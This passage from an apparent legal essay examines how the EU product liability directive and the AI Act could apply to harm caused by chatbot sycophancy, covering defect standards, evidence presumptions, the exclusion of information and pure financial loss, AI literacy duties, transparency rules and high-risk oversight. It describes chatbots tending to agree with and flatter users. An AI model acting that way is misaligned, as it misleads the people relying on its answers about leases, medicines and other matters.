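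A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The recitals also treat some misuse as foreseeable, including lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. Companies cannot exclude their liability to an injured person by contract, including through terms of use. However, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user was also at fault, and failing to check an answer could count as fault.

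The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This matters for sycophancy because the developer holds the test results and training records that a user would need.

Two limits in the directive will keep many complaints about chatbots out of court. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so Moffatt's air fare would not qualify. Its recitals also state that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice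 suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A developer could argue that a chatbot's false answer is like an error in a text. That comparison is reasonable for a single wrong fact but less convincing for sycophancy, which is a tendency of the software across millions of conversations. No court has yet had the chance to rule on the argument.

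### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before harm occurs on "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. The definition of deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A lawyer who drafts a brief with ChatGPT is therefore a deployer, but someone who asks it about their own rash is not and has no duties under the Act.

The original 2024 version of Article 4 required providers and deployers to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one that only required the Commission and member states to encourage companies to train people. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that legislators changed in several respects before it took effect on 27 July 2026. Companies would therefore need to check the amended Article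 4 to know whether they must still train anyone. Both the original and the Commission's proposal cover training for people who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, and neither requires a developer to teach its customers how to spot sycophancy.

Article 50 protects the public directly. As Blanchard and colleagues note, it requires that users be informed and that AI-generated content be identifiable. People who know they are talking to a machine may be more careful, but nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT already knows this. Article 50 does not require a notice that the machine tends to agree with users.

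The EU AI Act's strongest rules on human review apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible before they turn to information and training. They must also build the system so that a person can oversee it effectively, and help that person stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer would not meet that standard if it told a clerk to approve hundreds of automated decisions a day without the time to read them or the power to reject them.

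This is a much better account of what human review requires than an instruction to check important information. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. A general-purpose assistant that someone consults at home about a lease or a medicine will not normally count as high-risk, so the duties will not cover it even after those dates.
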